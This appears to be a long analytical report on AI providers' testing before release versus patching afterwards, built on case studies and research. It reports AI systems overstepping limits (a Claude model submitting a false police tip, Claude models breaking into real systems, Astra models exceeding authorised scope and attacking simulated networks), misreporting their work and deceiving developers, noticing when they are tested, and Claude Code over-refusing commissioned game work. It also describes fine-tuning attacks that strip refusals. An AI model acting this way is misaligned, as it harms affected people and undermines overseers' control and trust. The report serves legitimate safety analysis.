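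The earlier worked example assumed that one patch in four might introduce a new flaw. OpenAI made about five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year and reversed at least one, which is close to that rate. Five updates are far too few for an estimate, and these changed the model's general behaviour, where side effects are most likely. Routine updates to a filter should go wrong less often. Still, given this record, the assumption doesn't seem absurdly pessimistic.

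A patch can also fail by blocking too much. In autumn 2026, developers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had begun to refuse commissioned work on recreating existing games (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*). One complaint described "a blanket category rule against 'games'", with no exemption for people who had been hired to do the work. If a change to a safeguard caused these refusals, Anthropic may have reduced one risk, such as copyright infringement, while blocking customers' legitimate work. These customers at least notice immediately, because the tool stops working for them.

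Emergency patches are especially risky because there is little time to test them. OpenAI can't have put its Sunday-night system prompt through the kind of A/B comparison it uses for planned updates. The risk was reasonable because a harmful model was already in use, and the rollback soon made the prompt unnecessary.

A provider that updates often therefore has to repeat pre-deployment testing with every change. xAI caused a serious failure with a small edit to the code around its model, and a company could do the same even after examining each new model for months.

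### Taking a model away from people who depend on it

In April 2025, OpenAI removed a days-old version of GPT-4o, and hardly anyone wanted it back. When it tried to remove GPT-4o altogether in August, many users objected.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model, and others missed its warmer manner or described losing it as losing a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote on X that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on had been a mistake. OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

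The servers were no harder to change in August than in April, but by August GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 15 months. People had learned what it was good at, written instructions for it and grown attached to its style. A rollback in the first week takes away almost nothing that anyone depends on, but the same change after a year can disrupt many people's work and private lives, and a decent provider has to take that into account.

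In August, OpenAI was replacing an old product, not responding to an emergency, so the protest doesn't show that users could stop a provider from removing a model that was helping people build weapons. OpenAI's commitments to business customers already make an exception for safety, and most users would presumably accept one too.

The difficulty is greatest for flaws that people like. The longer a model that encourages emotional dependence stays in service, the more dependent users it will have, and those users will object most strongly to its removal. A sudden withdrawal may also harm those who are vulnerable. In the worked example of the economics of patching, each flaw did a fixed amount of harm per day until it was patched. Here, the correction itself does harm, and a later correction does more. A provider that once undid this kind of flaw in 24 hours, and assumes it always can, is likely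 to test too little for it.

In its first account of the April episode, OpenAI wrote that no single default personality could suit 500 million people and promised several to choose from. This may be a partial solution, because users should mind a change of model less if they can keep a familiar tone. But each personality is another version to test, and an agreeable one might bring back some of the sycophancy that OpenAI had just removed.

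### A false police tip that took 72 days to find

On July 18, 2026, at 11:27 pm, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It falsely claimed to remember seeing someone who matched a description near the scene, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police nine days after that, on October 7.

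Anthropic was running the model itself, and had asked Claude to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. It told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it didn't rule out submitting forms. Providing information is an obvious example task for a page that asks for information about a murder. Anthropic's list covered the dangers it could think of, but not what Claude did.

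This case differs from the others because no customer was using the model. The flaw didn't reach the public through a release, so "exposure time" doesn't strictly apply. But the case is a good test of how quickly a provider notices what its own system has done. Anthropic controlled the model, its instructions and the computers it ran on, and had a transcript of every step. Someone at the company could have read about the tip that same night.

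The company didn't read it because there were far too many transcripts. Its review began in July 2026 with cybersecurity evaluations, in which it deliberately asks a model to attack a test system. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the company then widened the search to other runs with possible internet access, looking first for incidents as severe as break-ins and only later for milder ones. That order was sensible, but it delayed the review of a false statement to the police.

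Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard it was to find cases in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three. The model had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The scan missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic found it only in August, about seven months later, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models.

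Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and a Claude model reviewed those. At one minute per transcript, that review would have taken one person about 77 years of full-time work. The search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious. Providers of this size can therefore check their records only with the help of AI, and they find mainly the kinds of behaviour that they tell it to look for.

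The false tip did little damage, but only because the police website marked it as spam and it never reached a homicide investigator. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police found the tip in their records only after Anthropic told them about it. Officials didn't explain why the site had treated it as spam. If a detective had received the tip, the 81-day delay in detecting and reporting it would have left plenty of time to search for a witness who didn't exist, or to suspect an innocent person who had been in the area. The police department called the delay "unacceptable".

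Anthropic had switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations by the time it published its findings on October 9. It plans to keep access off until it confirms that new monitoring software reliably catches such behaviour. The company says the software blocked every case described in the findings, which is encouraging, although it already knew about those cases when it checked. Anthropic is also changing how it trains Claude. It attributes most of the incidents to what it calls "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop.

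The temporary fix also has a drawback for safety. Anthropic deliberately gave some of the evaluations internet access to grade Claude on real-world tasks. While access is off, the company can't run those tests normally, and it may learn less about how its next models behave on real websites before customers use them there.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) calls the real-world impact of all these milder cases minimal. The company investigated itself and didn't say how many incidents it had found or how many transcripts it had read, so outsiders can't calculate a rate. It also didn't name the affected organisations, partly at their request. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reported that the Philadelphia police made their own case public in a statement that day. The other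 organisations remain unnamed, apart from a link-shortening service whose operator had contacted Anthropic.

### How long the flaws lasted

The table compares the four cases. The times for GPT-4o's update run from the start of the rollout.

| Case | What the company tested | Time to notice | Time to correct | Harm that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Usefulness, personality, misuse and user reactions, but not sycophancy | About 3 days | New system prompt the same night, full rollback about 2 days later | Whatever people had already done on the model's advice |
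| Grok update, July 2025 | Unknown | Less than 16 hours | Public replies stopped 16 hours after the update, faulty code removed within days | Posts that people had read or copied, and perhaps a tendency in the model |
| GPT-4o withdrawal, August 2025 | Unknown | About a day | Restored to paying subscribers within days | Disruption and distress, and no GPT-4o for people on the free plan |
| False police tip, July 2026 | Not a release, but the instructions banned several actions and left out form submissions | 72 days | Internet access off within 11 days of discovery, retraining under way | Very little, because the police website marked the tip as spam |

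The companies noticed a fault quickly when many people could see it and had a reason to complain. Grok's posts were public. ChatGPT's flattery appeared in private conversations, but in so many that users soon began discussing it with each other, and the people who lost GPT-4o noticed immediately. By contrast, nobody outside Anthropic had any reason to suspect that an AI model had written the tip. A fault's severity seems to have mattered less than its visibility. The January break-in was much more serious than the flattery, but it took about 70 times as long to find as the flattery, which OpenAI found in three days.

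The companies usually took longer to discover a problem than to correct it. OpenAI had new instructions running on the day it recognised the problem, and Anthropic cut off internet access within 11 days of finding the tip, after more than two months of not knowing about the problem. GPT-5.2 Thinking's mistaken setting, which lasted 25 days, and the filters missing from Anthropic's contractor platforms for eleven months fit the same pattern.

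These cases are also biased towards flaws that lasted a short time. A flaw appears in the record only after someone has found it and a company or its users have made it public. The record leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet, which have lasted for an unknown time, and it may never include a jailbreak that an attacker keeps secret.

The difference affects how much a provider should test. With the figures in the earlier worked example, a company that expected all its flaws to last five days, like GPT-4o's sycophancy, would do no testing before launch. Suppose instead that its flaws were an equal mixture of three kinds that lasted 16 hours, five days and 80 days, roughly like the two faulty updates and the false tip. The average would be about 29 days, and the company should test for about 21 days. The third kind would justify nearly all of that testing, so testers should concentrate on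 behaviour that users don't see and therefore can't report, rather than on rudeness or flattery, which users will report within days.

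## How much testing hosted models get before release

On April 11, 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update, the Financial Times reported that the company had sharply cut its safety testing. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and other groups had recently had only days to assess new models, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023. This is the most direct evidence for claim A, that providers do less pre-deployment testing on models they can patch. But it is much better evidence that OpenAI shortened its testing than that the ability to patch was the reason.

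### Six months for GPT-4, days for o3

Some testers had less than a week to test o3, which OpenAI was about to release, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. One tester called this "reckless" at a time when the company should have been growing more cautious. Testers also complained that they lacked resources and that the work was less thorough.

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had committed to special tests for misuse such as building biological weapons. In these tests, developers train a model further on specialist data, with help from outside experts, to see how dangerous it could become. An ordinary test can underestimate the danger if the model refuses to answer or hasn't practised the task. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had run these special tests only on older, less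 capable models. OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini gave a result for a specially trained GPT-4o but none for o3-mini itself.

OpenAI also ran some tests on "checkpoints", versions of a model saved while developers are still working on it. If training continues after the tests, users get a model that nobody has tested in its final form. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

In its reply, OpenAI defended the shorter testing period more than it denied it. The company said that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automated tests had made the process more efficient. It also pointed out that no agreed standard requires the special training tests. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

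The sources were anonymous, and unhappy testers are more likely than satisfied ones to call a journalist. The comparison may also exaggerate the change, since the six months could cover everything OpenAI did to GPT-4 before launch, while "days" is how long particular testers had with o3. Still, eight sources is a lot for a story of this kind, and OpenAI didn't offer a longer figure.

Automation could make up for only part of the difference. To fit six months of testing into one week, testers would have to work about 26 times as fast. A computer can ask and grade a fixed set of questions overnight, but speeding up is much harder for people who have to invent attacks. Beating Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge took about 50 hours on average, and a tester with four working days has about 32 hours.

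### An experimental label and a missing report

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model. About three weeks later it published the model card, a document describing a developer's tests and their results. Google told critics that it had run its safety tests before the release.

If so, the case is not evidence for claim A. Still, the public could use the model for three weeks before outsiders could read what Google had tested or learn whether anyone outside the company had been able to examine it. Late reporting can weaken testing indirectly, because a company that has to publish its results on launch day has more reason to make sure they look thorough, but this is a guess about incentives. Nothing in the Gemini case contradicts Google's account.

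The "experimental" label warned people to expect flaws but did not reduce the number of people exposed to them. OpenAI did limit that number in June 2026, when it gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request. McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Hosting makes such a launch practical because the provider can grant or revoke each customer's access. The control that makes it tempting to test less can therefore also make a launch more cautious.

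In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Repeating every test of dangerous capability on a model no more capable than one the company has already examined will probably teach it little. But behaviour can get worse without any gain in capability, as happened with the GPT-4o update later that month. Exempting less capable models from reporting therefore leaves out the kind of flaw routine updates are most likely to introduce.

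OpenAI may have tested GPT-4.1 as carefully as any other model, but outsiders can't tell without a report. The case is therefore weak evidence about testing, though it is good evidence that a company could launch a widely used model without reporting how it was tested.

### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Gangwar writes that observers expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorised and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

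These faults are worse together. If an agent deletes files without permission and leaves the deletion out of its report, the user, who could otherwise have complained the same day, may not find out for weeks. The exposure time would then be long however quickly OpenAI could write a patch, and by the earlier arithmetic a long exposure time justifies more testing.

The patch would also have been slow, because a habit of exceeding instructions, like flattery, is in the weights. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), OpenAI plans to build later versions on the same base model while working on these faults. It is therefore doing the repair before release instead of afterwards. The decision to shelve the model rather than launch it and correct it later doesn't contradict the economic argument, because even a company guided entirely by that argument might have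 done the same.

The decision had a commercial cost. Jackson notes that it came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic in response. But OpenAI was under unusual pressure to be careful. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, according to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. It is hard to say whether the same test results would have stopped the release without that pressure.

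Blocking evaluations would not have stopped the release automatically, because OpenAI's managers decide whether to act on the results. Under the company's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a release needs, and OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendation. The board's safety committee oversees these decisions.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17, 17 to 47 days after GPT-6.1 would have. Citing OpenAI's safety report, Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That sounds like a milder form of the reporting fault that helped stop GPT-6.1's release. OpenAI also noticed that the new model had become easier to jailbreak and adjusted its refusals, which Mowshowitz thinks only partly solved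 the problem.

OpenAI therefore launched GPT-6.2 with known flaws, which matches part of claim B about models that providers can patch. It disclosed the flaws, and every model has some. But the case shows that OpenAI doesn't require a new model to be at least as good as the last one on every safety test. Small declines can add up when a company releases often. If each version were 5% worse than its predecessor on some measure, the tenth would be 63% worse than the original, though no single comparison would look alarming. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI is falling behind even if scores stay equal, because the models' tasks are getting harder and the tests more misleading.

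Retraining can also make the tests less informative. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 but warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily remove what made it fail. Barez argued that the improvement has to hold in other situations too.

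### Three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra

The day after it launched GPT-6.2, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The document divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's staff, and public release. A model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese account of the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

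Before staff can use a model in their normal work, OpenAI tests whether it gets around security restrictions. OpenAI also replays records of earlier programming work to see how the new model would have behaved. Staff then use the model on real tasks, with access to the internet and the company's source code and internal messages, and what they learn helps OpenAI decide whether to release it. Before the public gets the model, the company runs more safety tests and attacks it with an automated system. Outside groups test the most capable models.

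Staff who use a model for real work can find faults that prepared questions miss, because that work produces situations no tester thought to include. But a model that misbehaves during this use could damage the company's systems.

The same document lists investigation after release as one of the main protections for public models. AI agents and human reviewers look for users trying to misuse a model and for models misbehaving on their own. So OpenAI has made its checks before release stricter, but it still relies on repairing models later.

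According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the outside group, which studies biological risks, received access to the model 22 days before its release, on October 26, 2026. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on October 30, received updated versions on November 6 and gave OpenAI its final report on November 13, four days before the release.

That is longer than the "days" of April 2025 and far shorter than GPT-4's six months. It covers only one group's testing in one subject, so we can't infer from it how long OpenAI tested the model overall. But SecureBio could test the model with its biology filters switched off, and it also received a version without any biological safeguards. This access let it measure separately what the model could do, what its training made it refuse and what the filters caught.

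This proved useful within days. DNA synthesis companies screen their customers' orders, and one of SecureBio's tests asks a model to help get dangerous sequences past that screening. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request, even with their filters off, but the new one refused only 2.1%. It sometimes substituted a harmless sequence and kept helping, though the same method might have worked for the dangerous one. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

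Users would probably not have noticed a difference at first, because the versions with normal safeguards blocked every request throughout. But the flaw weakened the second line of defence. The model would hardly ever have refused someone with a jailbreak that beat the filters, or a trusted customer for whom OpenAI had switched them off. OpenAI fixed the flaw before launch, though a provider that relied entirely on patching could have left it for later.

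SecureBio's four-day test also shows that a short test can be good. The group already had the questions, the software to run them and earlier models' results for comparison, so a fall from 100% to about 2% stood out immediately. It would have needed much longer to discover a danger it had no test for. A shorter testing period, like Mozilla's narrower tests of Firefox, should therefore mainly make new faults harder to find.

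Other outsiders have had access to OpenAI's recent models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on alignment tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI models. The sections on alignment and on how easily people can monitor the model fill about 50 pages. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes an attack on a simulated company network using GPT-6.2 Astra with the model's cybersecurity safeguards disabled. The institute published those results two weeks after the launch, but it may have run the tests before or after the launch.

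On November 16 OpenAI went further and announced that four outside organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). It announced this a day before launching GPT-6.2, so any benefit will probably show up in later models.

Giving outside testers access before release doesn't guarantee that they will finish testing by then. On September 28, more than three weeks after the date on GPT-6 Astra's system card, the AI Security Institute reported that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson reports that the model invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The institute may have told OpenAI some of this before the launch, but the public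 learned of it only after the model was in use.

The number of days spent on testing is also becoming a worse measure of how well a model has been tested. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. A model that behaves well because it has noticed the test could pass a six-month evaluation as easily as a six-day one. Extra weeks of the same questions would not help, but replaying real work may, because it looks less like a test.

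### Competition, automation, smaller steps or patching

There are at least four plausible reasons why a company might spend less time on testing, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Competition | Every developer tests less when rivals are close, including developers that publish their weights |
| Faster automated tests | Testing takes fewer days but finds as many flaws |
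| Smaller steps between versions | Minor updates get short tests, and large advances still get long ones |
| Ability to patch | Companies cut tests for flaws that they can notice and correct quickly, and keep tests for irreversible harm |

Competition has the most direct support. The Financial Times' sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI has since argued that a lab that holds back on its own can lose ground to competitors, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Competition was also weaker when OpenAI tested GPT-4, before ChatGPT's success drew so many companies into the market.

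Faster automated tests explain some of the change, as SecureBio's quick result suggests. They can't explain all of it, because the people doing the testing said it had become less thorough and complained about missing tests.

Smaller steps between models would explain why GPT-4.1 got less testing, since OpenAI didn't consider it a frontier model. They don't explain o3 well, because it was one of the most capable models of its time and should have been tested at length. Testing a model less because it is a small step is also risky. Judging by its name, GPT-6.1 Astra was a small step from GPT-6 Astra, yet it behaved badly enough that OpenAI shelved it.

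The ability to patch hosted models can't by itself explain why testing shrank between 2023 and 2025, because developers could patch them in both years. GPT-4 was a hosted model whose safeguards OpenAI could change after release, but testers still had six months with it. Patching did become faster over those years, as researchers learned to retrain filters from a single example of a jailbreak, but probably not by enough to replace months of testing.

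OpenAI's choice of which tests to skip also counts against this explanation. A company that cut testing because it expected to fix flaws later should have cut the tests for biological weapons last, since no patch can undo an attack. But according to the Financial Times, those were among the tests that OpenAI did not run on its newer models. They are slow and expensive, so a company in a hurry would be likely to cut them.

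The special training tests show what a model could do after someone has trained it further for a harmful purpose. Users of a hosted model can't do that without the provider's permission, so the tests may have seemed less urgent to OpenAI for o3 than for a model anyone could download. If so, OpenAI was relying on its control over the model, but not specifically on its ability to patch it.

The stricter testing of 2026 is also hard to attribute to patching, because OpenAI's models were at least as easy to patch then as in 2025. Several other things had changed. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its frontier training after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave that break-in and Astra's growing ability to attack computer systems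 as the company's reasons for concern. The US government had also begun to review new models, and the heads of several rival companies were calling for a slowdown. All of this happened within a few months, so it is nearly impossible to say how much each change contributed to the stricter testing.

Patching could still matter a great deal when combined with competition. In the earlier worked example, a rival that doubles the cost of delay cuts testing only from 78 days to 64 at a company that can't patch, but leads a company that can patch within 20 days to stop testing altogether. The second company's managers could truthfully say they stopped because of the rival, but the rival would have had a much smaller effect if they had been unable to patch.

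The Financial Times' sources and the history of OpenAI's testing therefore cannot rule out an effect of patching. Differences in testing from one year to the next mostly reflect changes in competition, public pressure and the models themselves. A better comparison would hold those constant by looking at how one company tests a hosted model and an open-weight model at about the same time. OpenAI released both kinds in August 2025, after delaying the open-weight models for more safety tests.

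## How testing differs when the weights are published

In July 2025, Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's imminent release of the weights of its gpt-oss models to allow more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote in a post that Gizmodo (2025) reproduced. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, an OpenAI research leader, as saying the model "can't be deprecated", meaning withdrawn from service.

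OpenAI published the models on August 5, about three weeks late, and said it took the extra time because it couldn't patch them after release. In April, some testers had complained of getting less than a week with o3, a stronger model that OpenAI hosts. This difference fits claim A, that providers do less pre-deployment testing on models they can patch.

Gizmodo also reported two rumours about the delay. Some people suspected that OpenAI was afraid of looking weak beside Kimi K2, a powerful open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on the day of Altman's post. One developer had heard that OpenAI found a serious problem just before launch. The second rumour is compatible with Altman's explanation, since a company that can't fix a model after release has a good reason to delay it if a problem turns up late.

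### OpenAI attacks its own model

Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) argue that developers of other open-weight models had neglected this by measuring only how often the released version refused harmful requests. So before OpenAI published the larger gpt-oss model, the researchers tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

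The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and it remained about as good as before at answering difficult science questions.

For the biology version, they also trained the model to search the web and gave it specialist material, including laboratory procedures with mistakes that o3 had inserted for the model to find. They trained the cybersecurity version on 264 hacking puzzles, which require breaking into a program to find a hidden piece of text.

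The training made a large difference in biology. On long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the researchers' estimate for human experts. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four internal tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" threshold for biology and concluded that gpt-oss would stay below the threshold even if an attacker fine-tuned it.

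Fine-tuning hardly helped with cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed for other reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. Neither the original nor the fine-tuned model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving three quarters of the professional-level puzzles would take 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to break into a live system would probably be noticed first.

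OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already do with other open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues write that they gave this question more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company could do little after publication. This is direct evidence that irreversibility changed how OpenAI assessed a model. But the change could also loosen the standard, because a dangerous model adds little danger if similar models are already available.

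Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still comparing gpt-oss with its rivals, and both did well enough in biology to make gpt-oss look less significant. A careful developer can therefore justify its own release more easily after less careful developers have released theirs. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small advances could bring open-weight models to a dangerous level. If that level were ten points above today's best open-weight model and each release added two points, five releases would reach it, though none would look like a big step.

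The comparison was also cautious because the researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its rivals, which probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. They ran their experiments on a near-final version of the model. A former employee had criticised OpenAI for testing hosted models this way, and the company used the same practice even for a model it couldn't recall.

### What the outside reviewers changed

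OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method, and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. It added the training material on faulty laboratory procedures, switched to a newer virology test, and reported more clearly whether a model had failed a question or refused to answer it. It also built a test from procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories but never put online, so a model couldn't have learned the answers from the internet.

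METR made 17 of the recommendations and called six of them urgent. One was to recheck ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory procedures. o3 had beaten human experts on OpenAI's three other biology tests, so ProtocolQA was the main evidence that o3 was still below the "High" threshold. An earlier version had overestimated the models' performance, and OpenAI corrected it and reran every model.

METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent recommendations. The sixth was to have clear criteria for rating a model "High". OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't tell METR what they were. METR could check how hard OpenAI had attacked the model, but not which result would have stopped the release. Undisclosed thresholds are better than none, but it is hard for outsiders to trust an evaluation that is meant to block a release when they don't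 know what counts as passing.

OpenAI also limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and it didn't ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR removed a comparison between the draft and final versions of the research at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions didn't change.

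Even so, OpenAI did more for gpt-oss than it had reportedly done in April for its newer hosted models. It ran the test, invited criticism of the method and published the results, even though gpt-oss was weaker than o3.

### Irreversible and editable

One reason not to read too much into this contrast is novelty. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reported that gpt-oss was OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2, and Altman said in the same post that the process was "new for us". A company may take more care over its first release of a given kind than over its fifth.

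The other is that publishing weights both prevents the developer from recalling the model and lets users alter it. Suppose OpenAI could delete every copy of gpt-oss at a day's notice, but users could fine-tune it until then. The company would still need to know what an attacker could turn it into. Now suppose OpenAI could never recall the model, but nobody could alter it. The company could then skip the fine-tuning test, but it would need to make the model's refusals as strong as possible, because any gap would be permanent. OpenAI's extra test therefore responds mainly to users' ability to edit the model, whereas claim A is about the company's inability to patch it.

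The behavioural safeguards in gpt-oss were no better than those in OpenAI's hosted models, which suggests that irreversibility alone didn't raise the standard. OpenAI found that both gpt-oss models resisted known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar ability. They were worse than o4-mini at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, and OpenAI wrote that it didn't yet know why. On questions about real people, the larger model gave wrong answers 49% of the time, compared with 36% for o4-mini. OpenAI expected this from a smaller model, but it still published a model with known weaknesses that it could not correct in the copies people had downloaded.

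For refusals, this may have been a reasonable choice. In the earlier worked example, a flaw lasted 500 days in a model that nobody could patch and 20 days in one that the provider could patch. If everyone left the safeguards in place, closing a gap in the refusals before launch would therefore prevent 25 times as much harm in the unpatchable model. But if 96% of the harm would come from people who would strip out the refusals anyway, closing the gap would prevent only 4% of 500 days' harm, or 20 days' worth, the same as in the hosted model. Above 96%, the open-weight developer would have less reason than a host to look for gaps.

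For help with weapons, the share may well be that high. An attacker doesn't need OpenAI's expertise or a million dollars to remove refusals, because other people will already have done it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

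Nearly all the harm from flattery and bad medical advice comes from use of the model as published, because hardly anyone removes a safeguard to get them. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's sycophantic update as open weights, it could have released a better version, but it couldn't have made anyone switch. An open-weight developer therefore has good reason to test for this kind of behaviour much more than a host does. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* argues that irreversibility makes every step before release matter more. That seems right for a model's capabilities and everyday behaviour but doubtful for its refusals.

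A model can still be patched after its weights are published. A business that runs OpenAI's gpt-oss on its own servers can put a filter in front of it or retrain it, and OpenAI says in the model card that some businesses will need extra protections to match those on its hosted models. But each business has to notice a flaw and fix its own copy, so the flaw stays exposed for as long as anyone uses an unrepaired copy. By October 2025, people were downloading the larger gpt-oss model more than three million times a month.

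### Do other open-weight developers test more?

Open-weight developers' published reports suggest that most of them test less thoroughly than OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If companies tested mainly because they couldn't patch a model after release, open-weight developers would be the most thorough in the industry.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, found that companies differ widely in how they decide when to publish weights and have no common standard. Meta had published its most advanced open-weight models without any public assessment against its own safety framework. Mistral, a French developer, had published a framework for moderating what users type but nothing comparable on dangerous capabilities. Özcan and colleagues conclude that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too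 dangerous to release.

They finished the report a few days before gpt-oss came out. Later that year, Casper and colleagues looked at developers' documents for the most downloaded 2025 model family from each of ten organisations, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They counted how many mentioned each of five safety measures.

| Measure | Model families that mention it |
|---|---|
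| Removing harmful material from training data | 6 of 10 |
| Testing what happens when someone tampers with the model | 1 of 10 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Ways of tracing copies of the model | 0 of 10 |

Gpt-oss was the only family with tampering tests. Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may have taken a measure without mentioning it, and some of the six mentions of training data were only a sentence or two long. Several of the developers had also published separate filters for businesses to run alongside their models, but the table leaves these filters out because a user can switch them off.

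*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, reviewed a larger group of 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation standards the paper proposed, and most met none. Developers couldn't have aimed for standards that nobody had yet proposed, and the two reviews aren't fully independent because they share an author, Stephen Casper. But their findings are consistent, and the second review shows that gpt-oss hadn't set a trend by spring 2026.

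Light testing is easier to defend for a weak model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends lighter checks for models well behind the best hosted ones and the most intensive checks for any that overtake them. It adds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare an open-weight model with what people can already use, so developers often lack the evidence to decide which group their model belongs to.

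Open-weight models are also catching up with hosted ones. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best hosted models on a set of cybersecurity tasks. In its 2026 results, the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched hosted models released four and five months earlier, respectively. A developer that relied on its model being far behind in 2025 should test again.

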